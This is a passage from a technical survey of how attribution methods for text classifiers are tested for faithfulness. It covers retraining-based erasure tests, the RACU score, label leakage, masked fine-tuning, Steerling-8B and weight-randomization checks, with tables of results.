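| Food 101 (dishes) | 84.54 | 68.37 | 78.36 | 80.87 | 8.34 |

The gradient and IG did worse than random removal on all three datasets at every removal level. In the last column, removing the informative pixels left the retrained networks with almost nothing to learn from, so retraining does not hide every difference between methods.

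These results don't apply directly to text, because Hooker and colleagues ranked signed image derivatives, one per color value, whereas the gradient norm for a token is unsigned. When they squared the image scores before ranking, which gives the same order as taking absolute values, the gradient and IG became slightly better than random.

Some of the gradient's failure on images seems to be real. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, built images from two blocks, a handwritten digit that determined the class and a meaningless pattern, with the digit randomly placed at the top or bottom. The gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks, while those of networks trained to resist small adversarial changes highlighted only the digit. Because the informative block was known in advance, this result does not depend on retraining.

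### Redundant words

In "The movie is great. I really liked it.", an attribution may correctly rank "great" first. ROAR then masks that word, and the retrained classifier learns to use "liked" instead. Accuracy hardly falls, as if the attribution had picked an unimportant word.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledged this problem of redundancy. If accuracy falls, the removed features were very likely informative. If it doesn't, either the attribution was wrong or other features held the same information. They expected redundancy to show up as a sharp fall in accuracy once the last copy was removed, which was one reason they tested several levels of removal. But if the original classifier ignores "liked", a faithful attribution may rank it near the bottom, and accuracy may not fall until most of the text is gone. A good ROAR result is therefore evidence for an attribution, but a bad one is inconclusive.

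The effect of redundancy depends on the data. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) applied ROAR to a BERT classifier that was 92.66% accurate on short passages from film reviews. Accuracy fell to 74.59% after they deleted the 10% of tokens with the highest leave-one-out scores and retrained. Short passages evidently offer few substitutes for a deleted sentiment word, but a 2,000-word hospital record may mention the same illness many times.

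Hooker and colleagues already proposed a remedy in the supplement to their paper. For a model that outputs yes if either of two features is present but uses only one of them, they advised recomputing the scores after each retraining. They considered this unnecessary for deep networks, and their experiments were also too large for it.

### Recomputing the scores

Madsen and colleagues based their test for text, Recursive ROAR, on this. They mask the top-scored 10% of tokens, train a new model on the masked texts, and use it to score the remaining visible tokens. Then they mask another 10% and repeat, keeping earlier masks in place. They mask tokens instead of deleting them to keep the text the same length. The example has ten tokens, counting the periods, so each round masks one. The first round masks "great". The new model then has to rely on "liked", so a faithful attribution ranks that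 word first, and the second round masks it.

They checked the method on Hooker and colleagues' artificial data, with its four informative features out of 16:

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}, \qquad y = 1 \text{ if } z > 0, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

Here $z$ determines the label, $a$ is nonzero only for the four informative features, $\eta$ is the shared noise, and $\epsilon$ is separate noise for each feature. Madsen and colleagues fitted a linear model and used its weights as the attribution. Recursive ROAR produced the same accuracy curve as removing the four informative features first, and ordinary ROAR did worse.

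The check shows that recursion finds redundant information about the label. It is weaker evidence about faithfulness, because the "correct" order is based on the data and doesn't account for how the model uses the other 12 features to cancel noise.

Masking 10% at a time also leaves some redundancy in long texts, because many tokens are masked before the model is retrained. On hospital records, masking the top 10% by IG (about 51 tokens) lowered RoBERTa's score to 65%. Masking only ten tokens, but retraining and rescoring after each one, lowered it to 55%. Smaller steps would therefore give higher faithfulness scores, but require far more training.

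### From two curves to one number

Madsen and colleagues summarize a deletion curve with the relative area between curves (RACU). Let $r_i$ be the share of tokens masked at step $i$, $p_i$ the model's performance when the attribution determines which tokens are masked, and $b_i$ its performance under random masking. At the last step, $I$, every token is masked.

$$\text{RACU} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{I-1} \frac{1}{2}(r_{i+1}-r_i)\bigl[(b_i-p_i)+(b_{i+1}-p_{i+1})\bigr]}{\sum_{i=1}^{I-1} \frac{1}{2}(r_{i+1}-r_i)\bigl[(b_i-b_I)+(b_{i+1}-b_I)\bigr]}$$

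The numerator is the area between the random curve and the attribution's curve, counted as negative wherever the attribution does worse than random. The denominator is the area between the random curve and the performance with all tokens masked.

For example, suppose accuracy is 90% on full texts and 50% on fully masked ones. With half the tokens masked, accuracy is 70% if the tokens are chosen at random and 55% if they are chosen by attribution. The gap between the curves goes from 0 to 15 points and back to 0, an average of 7.5. The random curve starts 40 points above the fully masked level, then falls to 20 and 0, an average of 20. RACU is 7.5/20, or 37.5%.

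Even a perfect attribution scores less than 100%, because both curves start from the same point. With steps of 10% and a random curve that falls in a straight line, the maximum score is 90%.

### Eight datasets and two architectures

Madsen and colleagues applied Recursive ROAR to RoBERTa and an LSTM with attention, training each with five seeds. They used eight datasets. Two contain film reviews (SST and IMDB), and two contain hospital records, from which the model must detect diabetes or distinguish chronic from acute anemia. The other four are SNLI and three bAbI tasks, which pair artificial stories with questions whose answers depend on one, two or three sentences.

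They took derivatives with respect to each token's one-hot vector, which has a 1 for the actual token and a 0 for every other word in the vocabulary. The derivative's entry for the actual token equals ordinary gradient-times-input. The gradient score is the L2 norm over all entries, so it also reflects other words that could have appeared in that position. IG used 50 steps and a zero baseline.

RACU for RoBERTa, in percent, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets (higher is better):

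| Dataset | Gradient | Gradient-times-input | IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 25.4 (23.4 to 28.5) | 16.9 (13.9 to 18.0) | 35.1 (33.4 to 37.5) |
| SST | 26.1 (23.9 to 27.7) | 18.6 (14.0 to 22.7) | 32.9 (31.4 to 34.7) |
| SNLI | 50.7 (49.9 to 51.8) | 41.0 (40.5 to 41.4) | 56.7 (55.6 to 57.7) |
| Anemia | 18.2 (4.4 to 30.0) | 8.8 (−14.0 to 31.5) | 12.5 (5.5 to 23.8) |
| Diabetes | 57.9 (38.1 to 72.3) | 53.4 (24.1 to 76.6) | 26.1 (1.0 to 38.1) |
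| bAbI-1 | 64.2 (61.6 to 66.8) | 52.1 (48.4 to 53.9) | 48.2 (42.5 to 52.3) |
| bAbI-2 | 57.8 (55.8 to 59.8) | 48.1 (44.6 to 51.3) | 42.0 (37.2 to 45.8) |
| bAbI-3 | 34.0 (18.9 to 48.6) | 22.4 (10.0 to 38.3) | −27.9 (−77.0 to −9.9) |

RACU for the LSTM:

| Dataset | Gradient | Gradient-times-input | IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.1 (−0.2 to 5.5) | 28.4 (27.5 to 29.4) | 32.5 (31.5 to 33.4) |
| SST | 7.6 (5.6 to 9.9) | 28.0 (23.6 to 33.6) | 37.8 (32.5 to 42.4) |
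| SNLI | 18.7 (15.2 to 23.8) | −10.7 (−16.4 to −4.0) | −13.9 (−18.9 to −8.9) |
| Anemia | 1.0 (−3.1 to 3.8) | 0.8 (−2.7 to 3.5) | 4.9 (3.1 to 7.6) |
| Diabetes | 57.4 (50.4 to 65.2) | 33.7 (18.0 to 40.7) | 11.4 (−3.6 to 19.8) |
| bAbI-1 | 66.1 (59.6 to 72.0) | 71.2 (67.0 to 78.0) | 59.1 (51.7 to 65.9) |
| bAbI-2 | 66.3 (61.2 to 70.5) | 66.7 (54.3 to 74.7) | 34.6 (19.8 to 48.0) |
| bAbI-3 | 73.0 (65.4 to 82.1) | 53.9 (29.8 to 64.6) | 25.9 (16.8 to 34.4) |

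With RoBERTa, the gradient beat random masking on all eight datasets, and the intervals exclude zero. This is much better than the image results. IG clearly led on film reviews and SNLI, but the gradient clearly beat IG on the three bAbI tasks. On the hospital records, the intervals are too wide to say much about how the methods rank. Recursion mattered for diabetes, where ordinary ROAR did not show the gradient or gradient-times-input to be better than random with either architecture.

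The order also changes with the architecture. On SNLI, IG was the best of the three methods with RoBERTa and the worst with the LSTM, where it did worse than random masking. The reversal is smaller than it looks, because Madsen and colleagues masked only one of the two sentences, and the answer can often be predicted from the other. With the first sentence fully masked, the LSTM still scored 67%, compared with 78% on full texts. RACU expresses the gap as a share of this range, which is at most 11 points, so IG's −13.9% means that the LSTM scored on average at most about 1.5 points higher under IG masking than under random masking. RoBERTa's range was 20 points.

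Step size can also change how the methods rank. On IMDB with the LSTM, IG had the highest RACU of the three methods, but it was the worst over the first ten tokens when Madsen and colleagues masked one token at a time. They say their general conclusions hold when the step size changes. The dependence on task and model does hold, but a recommendation of IG for long reviews would not.

They also conclude that IG is rarely worth the extra computation. They estimate that it takes about 50 times as much as the gradient because it needs 50 derivatives. The reported running times for IMDB with RoBERTa were 8 minutes with random masking, 10 with the gradient and 130 with IG. For RoBERTa on film reviews, IG's lead of 7 to 10 points seems worth the extra computation if a developer wants to explain a few predictions, since computing 50 derivatives for one text is still fast. The running time is a serious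 obstacle mainly in tests like this one, which need scores for the whole dataset in every round.

### Which model the test measures

Every number in these tables comes from models other than the one a user would want to explain. Hooker and colleagues listed this as a limitation of ROAR, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, makes the same point about individual explanations. Recursion takes the test further from the original model, because that model's scores determine only the first 10% of the masks and the later scores come from each new model.

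A model may also ignore useful information. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) points out that an attribution describes what a model has learned, while retraining measures what a new model can learn from the remaining data. A fixed list of sentiment words would probably do well under ROAR on film reviews, even though it was compiled without access to any model, because masking those words removes information about the label.

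Madsen and colleagues accept the objection. They say their results measure the faithfulness of an attribution method for a given architecture and task, and they offer the confidence intervals as a guide to what one trained model is likely to show. The results are useful for choosing a default method, but much less so for a developer who has to defend one decision by one deployed model.

### How masking can reveal the label

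Madsen and colleagues computed their scores for the true label. If they had explained wrong predictions instead, masking the top tokens would have removed misleading evidence and helped the model. But choosing masks by the true label can leak information about the label into the masked text.

Their example is the word "bad". Suppose, with invented numbers, that it appears in 300 of 500 negative reviews and 200 of 500 positive ones (in phrases such as "not bad at all"), and that no other word is informative. A classifier that answers "negative" whenever it finds "bad", and "positive" otherwise, is correct for 300 negative and 300 positive reviews, or 60% of the total.

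In negative reviews, "bad" supports the true label, so it gets a high score and the tester masks it. In positive reviews, it opposes the true label, so it gets a negative score and stays. Because "bad" then appears only in positive reviews, a retrained classifier can predict "positive" for the 200 reviews that still contain it and "negative" for the rest, which is correct for 700 of the 1,000 reviews. Masking 300 occurrences of an informative word has raised accuracy from 60% to 70%. Masking "bad" everywhere would have lowered accuracy to 50%.

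In general, if the word appears in a share $a$ of negative reviews and a smaller share $b$ of positive ones, accuracy is $(1+a-b)/2$ before masking and $(1+b)/2$ afterwards, so masking raises accuracy whenever $a < 2b$. The problem is therefore worst for weak cues, which appear in both classes. Computing the scores for the predicted class would help little, because a good classifier usually predicts the true label.

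Recursion can fix some of the leaks that masking creates. If "bad" was masked only in the negative reviews, it becomes evidence for "positive" in the next round. A faithful attribution then gives it a high score in the positive reviews, so the tester masks it there too. But each round of masking can create new leaks.

The example depends on the sign of the scores. A gradient norm can be large for "bad" in both kinds of review. The tester then masks the word in both, and nothing leaks. In the paper's formulas, gradient-times-input and IG keep their signs. If the ranking used those signs, leakage put both methods at a disadvantage against the gradient. The only three negative values in the tables belong to these two methods, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

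Cai and colleagues prove a more general version for classes that share features, and they blame it for the poor results of gradients and IG on images. Hooker and colleagues' data support this explanation, since the bottom of a signed ranking evidently contains informative pixels. On ImageNet, networks trained on the 10% of pixels with the *lowest* IG scores reached 68.20% accuracy, compared with 70.38% for the highest 10% and about 63.6% for a random 10%.

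Cai and colleagues propose keeping the top-scored features instead of removing them. When they kept 10% of the pixels in images of handwritten digits, retrained networks reached 98.99% accuracy with IG, 94.38% with the gradient and 78.62% with random pixels. IG also came first on two other small datasets. Under ROAR, IG had done worse than random pixels on all three.

### Information in the mask itself

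Keeping the top features doesn't fully solve the problem, because the position of a mask can reveal the label even if the visible features don't. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) give an extreme case in *Have We Learned to Explain?*. They trained one network to select a single pixel from an image of a handwritten digit and a second to name the digit from that pixel. The second network was right 96% of the time. One pixel contains almost no information about the digit, but the first network could recognize the digit and signal it through the position of the pixel it chose. The researchers warn that a model retrained for ROAR can learn such codes.

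*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) showed that ordinary attributions leak in the same way. For example, if the class is the side of the image on which an object appears, a good attribution marks the object, ROAR covers it, and the retrained network predicts the class from the position of the covered area. Accuracy stays high, so ROAR gives the good attribution a bad score.

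They separate the two sources of information with an identity. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the altered image, and let $I$ stand for mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x')$$

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right, which the test should measure, is the information the visible pixels add once the mask is known. The second is the mask's information about the class. The third corrects for mask information that the altered image does not show. If the replacement is one fixed color, a network can detect exactly which pixels are missing, so the third term is close to zero and the left side includes nearly all of the mask's information about the class.

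To measure the leak, Rong and colleagues trained networks on the masks alone, without pixel values. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the best network reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from a smoothed form of IG, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

The leak also made the test's results inconsistent. Removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first should rank attribution methods in roughly the same order, but the correlation between the two rankings was −0.01. When Rong and colleagues filled each gap with a noisy average of its neighbors, which makes the mask hard to see, the correlation rose to 0.61. Rankings with and without retraining also became similar, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders of removal. They therefore dropped the retraining, which cut the computing time by about 99%. *Spectral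 Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses their test, ROAD, to check a new form of IG on ImageNet.

Text has no equivalent of replacing a removed pixel with the average of its neighbors, and a mask token is as visible as a gray square. Recursive ROAR masks the same share of every text, so the number of masks reveals nothing about the label, but their positions might. Pham and colleagues deleted tokens, which hides the positions better, and also tried replacing them with likely words predicted by BERT. Neither change would stop the leak in the "bad" example, which comes from the words that remain. Rong and colleagues measured how well a model can predict the label from the masks alone for images, but no one has done this for text.

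### What Madsen and colleagues concede

Madsen and colleagues accept that label leakage affects their results. They point to bAbI-3, where RoBERTa's performance under IG rose slightly at 60% masking, although removing information should never help. They add that leakage can make an attribution appear less faithful than it is, but not more.

If so, the positive values in the tables are reliable evidence that a method beats random masking, but the negative values are not evidence that it fails to, although the paper describes zero or negative values as "distinctly not faithful". Recursion was meant to make a bad result conclusive by ruling out redundancy, but leakage makes it inconclusive again. IG's −27.9 on bAbI-3 is especially doubtful because RoBERTa's accuracy on that task varied widely between seeds even on full texts. Comparisons between methods are also less reliable than comparisons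 with random masking, since methods can leak to different degrees.

They also accept the objection that the test requires a lot of computation. Nine masking levels, from 10 to 90%, and five seeds require 45 retrained models for a single attribution method on one dataset. Each round also requires new attribution scores for all the training texts. Madsen and colleagues considered this feasible for RoBERTa, but difficult for larger language models such as T5 and infeasible for attribution methods as slow as SHAP. Sarpong and Commey still count ROAR among the more defensible tests because it controls for unfamiliar input, but note that its computational demands have limited it to small-scale use.

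Madsen later rejected retraining. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) object that it takes a lot of computation, leaks the true label and relies on a substitute model. They kept the recomputed scores and the comparison with random masking, and looked for a way to apply both to a single model.

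## Fine-tuning a model on masked text so that erasure is familiar

Testers retrain the model because an ordinary classifier responds unpredictably to heavily masked text. Pretraining for models such as BERT and RoBERTa masks only about 12 or 15% of tokens, while an erasure test masks up to 100%. Later fine-tuning on complete texts can also reduce a model's ability to handle mask tokens. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar therefore fine-tune the model on both masked and complete texts. They can then run the whole test on a single model, which a developer can also deploy.

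### Masking half of every batch

Masked fine-tuning leaves half of the examples in each training batch complete, to protect performance on ordinary text. For each of the others, it draws a masking rate $r$ uniformly between 0 and 100% and masks each token with probability $r$. It also makes a masked copy of the validation set and keeps the model from the training epoch that does best on the original and masked validation sets together.

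Hase, Xie and Bansal's counterfactual training always hid at least half of the tokens, which left lightly masked texts unfamiliar. A uniform rate covers every level. In a text of $T$ tokens, the probability that the program masks one particular set of $k$ tokens and nothing else is

$$\int_0^1 r^k(1-r)^{T-k}\,dr = \frac{1}{(T+1)\binom{T}{k}}$$

Every number of masked tokens from 0 to $T$ is equally likely, and any set of tokens can be masked, but a particular set can be very rare. In a text of 20 tokens, exactly a given pair is masked once in 3,990 copies on average, and exactly a given set of ten once in about 3.9 million. The model still has to generalize from the masks used in training to those derived from an attribution.

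Madsen and colleagues tested masked fine-tuning with two sizes of RoBERTa on 16 classification datasets, with five seeds each. Eight of the datasets come from Recursive ROAR, and the others include BoolQ and CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. Averaged over the datasets, performance on complete texts did not fall unless they masked every training example instead of leaving half of each batch complete. Masked fine-tuning needed about twice as many epochs, and the larger model sometimes failed to converge on bAbI-2 and bAbI-3, in up to three of five runs.

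The models were first tested on fully masked texts. Only the length of the text is left, so a model should score at least as well as one that always predicts the most common class. Models with ordinary fine-tuning scored lower than that, which can happen if a model's default answer is arbitrary. In BoolQ, for example, the more common answer is correct 62% of the time, so a model that gives the other answer to every masked text scores 38%. Masked fine-tuning brought the models up to the expected level.

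### A statistical test for unfamiliar inputs

There is no such benchmark for partly masked texts, because nobody knows how well a model ought to do on them. For these, Madsen and colleagues adapted MaSF (short for Max-Simes-Fisher), a test from computer vision that compares a model's internal activations on new inputs with its activations on familiar ones:

1. Run the model on the validation texts, masked in the same way as the training texts, and record its activations in every layer.
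2. For each dimension of each layer, keep the largest value over all tokens in a text. The values from all the validation texts form a reference distribution for that dimension.
3. Run the model on a test text that has lost its top-scored tokens. For each dimension, compute a p-value, the probability of a value at least as extreme under the reference distribution.
4. Combine the p-values within each layer by Simes's method, then combine the layers by Fisher's method.
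5. Combine the results for all test texts, again by Simes's method, into one p-value for the whole masked test set.

Among several thousand p-values, some will be small by chance, and Simes's method corrects for this. It sorts the $n$ p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies the $i$-th by $n/i$ and takes the minimum. For the p-values 0.01, 0.04 and 0.30, the products are 0.03, 0.06 and 0.30, so the result is 0.03. Fisher's method adds the logarithms of the p-values, so it also detects texts that are slightly unusual in many layers.

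The researchers ran the test for each attribution method at each masking level, because the tokens a method scores highest are not a random selection. With a 5% threshold, masked texts passed consistently only after masked fine-tuning. For BoolQ, they suspect that ordinary fine-tuning on just 7,542 examples did not make the model completely forget the mask token.

Passing MaSF does not prove that the inputs come from the training distribution, because that is the test's null hypothesis, and a statistical test can reject a null hypothesis but never prove it. The failures after ordinary fine-tuning show that MaSF can detect masked text, but this is an easy case, since the reference texts for such a model would be complete and every mask token would stand out. It is harder to detect the difference between masks placed at random and masks placed by an attribution. Madsen and colleagues do not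 report how small a difference of this kind MaSF would detect.

MaSF also rejected fully masked texts on a few datasets, including bAbI-2, even after masked fine-tuning. The researchers attribute this to the reference set, which contains very few such texts, and they trust the performance check instead. This is reasonable, but it means MaSF's result depends on how many similar texts the reference set contains. The researchers also recommend reading MaSF together with ordinary performance figures, because familiar activations don't guarantee a sensible answer.

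### The deletion curve on one model

The erasure test is Recursive ROAR without the retraining. It recomputes the attribution scores with the same model after each round of masking and again summarizes the result with RACU.

Without retraining, no model can learn to infer the label from where the masks fall or which words remain, so the kind of label leakage shown with the word "bad" disappears. The test also takes much less computation. Five models per dataset, one per seed, are enough for every attribution method, whereas Recursive ROAR needed 45 for each method. Most of the remaining time is spent computing the attributions. For the smaller RoBERTa on the short passages of SST2, the gradient took 2 minutes, IG 4, leave-one-out 9 and Zhou and Shah's beam search 18. On the long reviews in IMDB, IG took almost 7 hours and leave-one-out 25 hours. Beam search was infeasible there because its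 number of forward passes grows with the square of the text's length.

### How a score can exceed 100%

Madsen and colleagues tested gradient-times-input, IG and leave-one-out in two versions. The signed version masks the tokens that most support the correct label first and those that oppose it last. The absolute version masks the tokens with the largest scores first, regardless of sign. Gradient norms have only an absolute version, and beam search has only a signed one.

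Suppose a positive review reads "The acting is great but the plot is dull." The attribution scores might be +0.6 for "great", −0.5 for "dull", and near zero for the other words. The signed version masks "great" first and keeps "dull" until the end, so the model predicts "negative" at almost every step. The absolute version masks "great" and then "dull", which leaves the model without evidence either way. Over many such reviews, accuracy falls toward zero with the signed version and toward chance with the absolute version.

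RACU treats performance on fully masked text as the lowest an attribution can reach, so performance below that level can push the score past 100%. In the earlier example, accuracy was 90% on full texts, 70% with a random half of the tokens masked and 50% with all of them masked. If masking by signed scores lowers accuracy at the halfway point to 20%, the average gap to the random curve is 25 points, and dividing by the reference area of 20 gives a score of 125%.

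On SST2, where random guessing would give 50%, accuracy averaged roughly 81% under random masking, 67% under absolute IG, 49% under signed IG and 25% under beam search.

The absolute versions are at a disadvantage because they mask opposing words early, which can restore the correct answer. Madsen and colleagues say that comparing the two kinds may be unfair and leave the judgment to the reader. Whether it is fair depends on what the attribution is for. Someone who asks why the model called the review positive wants "great" at the top and "dull" at the bottom, but someone who wants every word that influenced the model needs both near the top. A deletion test penalizes that second list even if it is correct. It is therefore safest not to compare signed scores with absolute ones.

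### What happened to the gradient methods

The table gives RACU in percent for the smaller RoBERTa on seven of the 16 datasets. In cells with two numbers, the first is for signed scores and the second for absolute scores.

| Dataset | Gradient (L2) | Gradient-times-input | IG | Leave-one-out | Beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 40.4 | −12.2 / 23.5 | 105.6 / 45.3 | 171.3 / 54.9 | 187.3 |
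| IMDB | 47.8 | −6.2 / 24.7 | 77.3 / 35.4 | 130.7 / 39.8 | not run |
| SNLI | 62.2 | 9.2 / 44.8 | 113.5 / 62.3 | 186.6 / 73.6 | 205.2 |
| BoolQ | 50.1 | −16.0 / 21.3 | 118.3 / 37.8 | 323.1 / 65.2 | 261.4 |
| CoLA | 43.4 | −8.3 / 27.1 | 27.5 / 29.8 | 177.2 / 57.9 | 172.7 |
| Diabetes | 91.8 | 51.1 / 87.9 | 115.8 / 90.5 | 193.4 / 89.0 | not run |
| bAbI-2 | 96.3 | 65.7 / 92.0 | 136.3 / 98.3 | 136.0 / 96.3 | 139.2 |

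The gradient norm beat random masking on all 16 datasets. Neither the gradient norm nor the absolute value of IG is reliably better than the other. The gradient norm had a higher RACU on nine datasets, and absolute IG led by at most 5 points on the other seven. With the larger RoBERTa, however, absolute IG also led on BoolQ and CoLA, and its lead on SST2 grew from 5 points to 19.

Keeping the sign of IG's attributions raises the score on SST2 from 45.3 to 105.6, and signed IG beat absolute IG on every dataset except CoLA. In Atanasova and colleagues' masking test, however, every unsigned score beat every signed one, and their paper did not explain why. The new results make it more likely that something went wrong with the signed rankings in that study.

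Signed gradient-times-input was the exception, with a negative RACU on half of the datasets. Madsen and colleagues find this surprising, since IG also multiplies a gradient by the input. RoBERTa's design may explain this. Its first layer adds a position vector to each word embedding and then normalizes the sum, so scaling the sum slightly does not change the output. The dot product of the gradient with the whole sum must then be zero. The word's score is therefore the exact negative of the score for the rest of the sum, which is mainly the position vector, so its sign carries little information about the word. IG with a zero baseline shrinks the word embedding but not the position vector, so the same cancellation does not occur along its path.

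RACU is a poor guide for comparing datasets. Signed leave-one-out scored 323.1 on BoolQ and 171.3 on SST2, but its average accuracy gap to random masking was 26 points on BoolQ and 52 on SST2. BoolQ's RACU is higher only because random masking lowers the model's accuracy little there, which makes the reference area small. The researchers therefore also report the unnormalized area.

Most scores are higher than under Recursive ROAR. The gradient rose from 26.1 to 40.4 on SST2 and from 57.8 to 96.3 on bAbI-2. On bAbI-3, IG rose from −27.9 to 100.9, which supports the suspicion that the earlier negative score came from the retraining test and its unstable models. Madsen and colleagues credit the increase to the absence of label leakage and to their models being more robust to missing words. But they list the old scores beside the absolute versions, so Recursive ROAR had probably ranked tokens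 by absolute value. If so, leakage through signed scores can't explain the old results, and any leakage must have had another source. The test and the model also both changed, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

### What the method leaves open

Madsen and colleagues claim that masked fine-tuning makes attributions more faithful, but this has not been tested directly. A direct test would also have to measure faithfulness on ordinary models, which they decline to do because their measure is invalid when masked text is unfamiliar to the model. A test that erases nothing could compare the two kinds of model. For example, Bastings and colleagues planted a spurious cue in the training data and checked whether attributions highlighted it.

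The results also favor methods that work by masking. Leave-one-out and beam search compute their scores with the same mask token as the test, so both benefit directly from a model that handles masks well. IG benefits less because its path in these experiments started from a vector of zeros, which the model had never seen. It therefore accounted for the difference between the text and a zero input, while the test measured the difference between the text and a masked input. IG might do better with the mask token's embedding as its baseline. Signed leave-one-out beat signed IG on 15 of the 16 datasets, but that gap partly reflects IG's baseline rather than its use of gradients.

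A more basic limit is that neither this method nor counterfactual training can explain a model that already exists. Developers have to choose masked fine-tuning before they build the classifier, and it may change how the classifier works. Often masking "great" in training reviews encourages the model to learn from "liked" as well, whereas an ordinary model might ignore it. The two models can have the same accuracy but rely on different words. In that case, attributions that are correct for the masked model are of little use for explaining the ordinary one.

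Testers who work with ordinary models face the opposite problem. In *Behind the [MASK]*, Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026) examined a BERT model for dementia screening that reads a speech transcript followed by "Patient has diagnosis" and a mask token, and predicts the masked word. The model was right on 83% of the test transcripts. When they masked the tokens that IG ranked highest, or started with those tokens masked and restored them, the effects on the predicted probability of dementia were weak or went the wrong way. They ranked tokens by positive score and by absolute score.

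Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde conclude that the attributions are not faithful. They may be right, but fine-tuning had taught the model to treat a mask token as the place for a diagnosis, and the test added more mask tokens to the transcript. With only 48 test transcripts and no training on masked speech, a weak effect could come from unfaithful attributions or from the model's response to the masks.

Masked fine-tuning relies on the mask token used in pretraining models such as BERT and RoBERTa. Most generative models are trained to predict the next token and have no mask token. For these models, Madsen and colleagues suggest masking random input tokens during training on the usual task, or telling an instruction-following model that parts of a text are redacted. They did not try either approach, and they expect the problem to be harder for generative models.

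### Masking from the start of pretraining

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) at the company Guide Labs extended the idea by building masking into pretraining. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* presents Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters. The model writes by filling in masked positions in blocks of 64 tokens, so it learns from masked text throughout training.

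The paper also turns familiarity with erasure into part of the definition of faithfulness. An attribution is faithful, for a given model and a given set of interventions, if it meets two conditions. Under *agreement*, the scores must predict what each intervention does to the output. If $\Delta\ell$ is the actual change in the logit and $\hat{\Delta}\ell$ the change that the scores imply, then

$$|\Delta\ell - \hat{\Delta}\ell| \le \xi$$

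for some chosen tolerance $\xi$. Under *validity*, the interventions must be ones that training supports, meaning that the model has trained on the altered inputs or that its training explicitly prepared it for them. In an ordinary model, the paper argues, gradients fail the first condition because they measure tiny changes, and erasure methods fail the second because the altered inputs are unfamiliar.

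The definition specifies which changes the scores have to predict, which Jacovi and Goldberg's leaves open. It is also stricter. Even scores that perfectly predicted the effect of masking on an ordinary next-token model would not count as faithful, because the model was never trained on masks. This is sensible for someone who wants to know how the model treats real text with a word missing, but less so for someone who wants to describe the model's computation on any input, familiar or not.

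Instruction tuning for diffusion models usually masks only the response, but Madsen, Ismail and colleagues also mask the prompt to keep masks familiar there, since a user will want scores for the prompt's tokens. Too much masking lowered the model's scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. During pretraining, the average masking rate rose from 20% to 80%, and MMLU scores fell in the second half. In two short continuations of the training, the model scored 41.6% with masking rates drawn uniformly and 28.0% with rates around 80%.

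Steerling-8B scores input tokens using IG with the mask token's embedding as the baseline. The model trained only on the two ends of the path from mask to word, because each position in training held either a word or a mask, never a vector between them. The paper incorrectly describes the whole path as a series of states that the model trained on.

Even with a familiar baseline, IG scores may not match the effects of erasure. The paper defines a token's importance as the fall in the logit when a mask replaces that token alone. Standard IG moves all the tokens along the path together, so its scores can differ from this fall. In the example with "great" and "liked", IG gives each word 0.5, but removing either one alone changes nothing. If only one token moved at a time, the fundamental theorem of calculus implies that its score would equal the effect of masking it, but each token would then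 need its own path. The paper's formula covers a single token and doesn't specify what happens to the others.

An erasure test would show how large the disagreement is, but the paper's argument for the token scores rests on validity alone. Steerling-8B routes its predictions through a layer of about 33,000 labeled concepts and a larger number of unlabeled ones, and the paper's four interpretability metrics evaluate this layer. They measure whether it detects the right concepts, keeps labeled and unlabeled ones apart, accounts for most of each prediction and links concepts to related words. All four improved as the researchers trained larger models with more computation. The researchers also tested whether strengthening a concept changes what the model writes, and compared the model with others of similar size on standard benchmarks.

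## Checks with randomized weights

Unlike erasure tests, which alter the text, a randomization check alters only the model. The tester replaces learned weights with random numbers, computes the attribution again and compares it with the original. If the scores barely change, they seem to contain little information about what the model learned. The check was first used on images, and its results for text are harder to interpret than they first appear.

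### Saliency maps and edge detectors

People usually display attributions for images as heat maps, called saliency maps, and tend to judge them by eye. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, showed that this can be misleading. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to the output of a classical edge detector, which outlines objects without using a trained model and so can't explain a classifier's decision.

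They proposed two checks. For weight randomization, they re-initialized a network's layers one after another, from the output layer down, and computed a new map at each stage. They also randomized single layers while keeping the rest. For label randomization, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorized more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

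They compared maps with four measures:

- the Spearman rank correlation of the signed scores
- the Spearman rank correlation of the absolute scores
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the means, variances and covariance of small patches
- the correlation between histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which summarize the direction of edges

To see what a low value looks like, they compared random noise with the maps of 50 photographs. All four measures averaged less than 0.005.

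The gradient passed both checks. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed the weight check because its maps stayed almost the same even when every layer had random weights.

For gradient-times-input and IG, the result depended on the measure. After Adebayo and colleagues randomized several blocks of layers in an ImageNet classifier, the outline of a bird was still visible in the attribution maps, and the SSIM, HOG and absolute rank correlations stayed high. But the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. Label randomization had a similar effect, reversing many signs but leaving the shape of the handwritten digit clear.

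### Where the remaining similarity comes from

An earlier workshop paper by the same group, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), drew a harsher conclusion about such methods. In a short reply, *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) traced the result for IG to two choices in the analysis.

One was the use of absolute values. With the signs kept, the correlation between the original and randomized scores dropped to zero.

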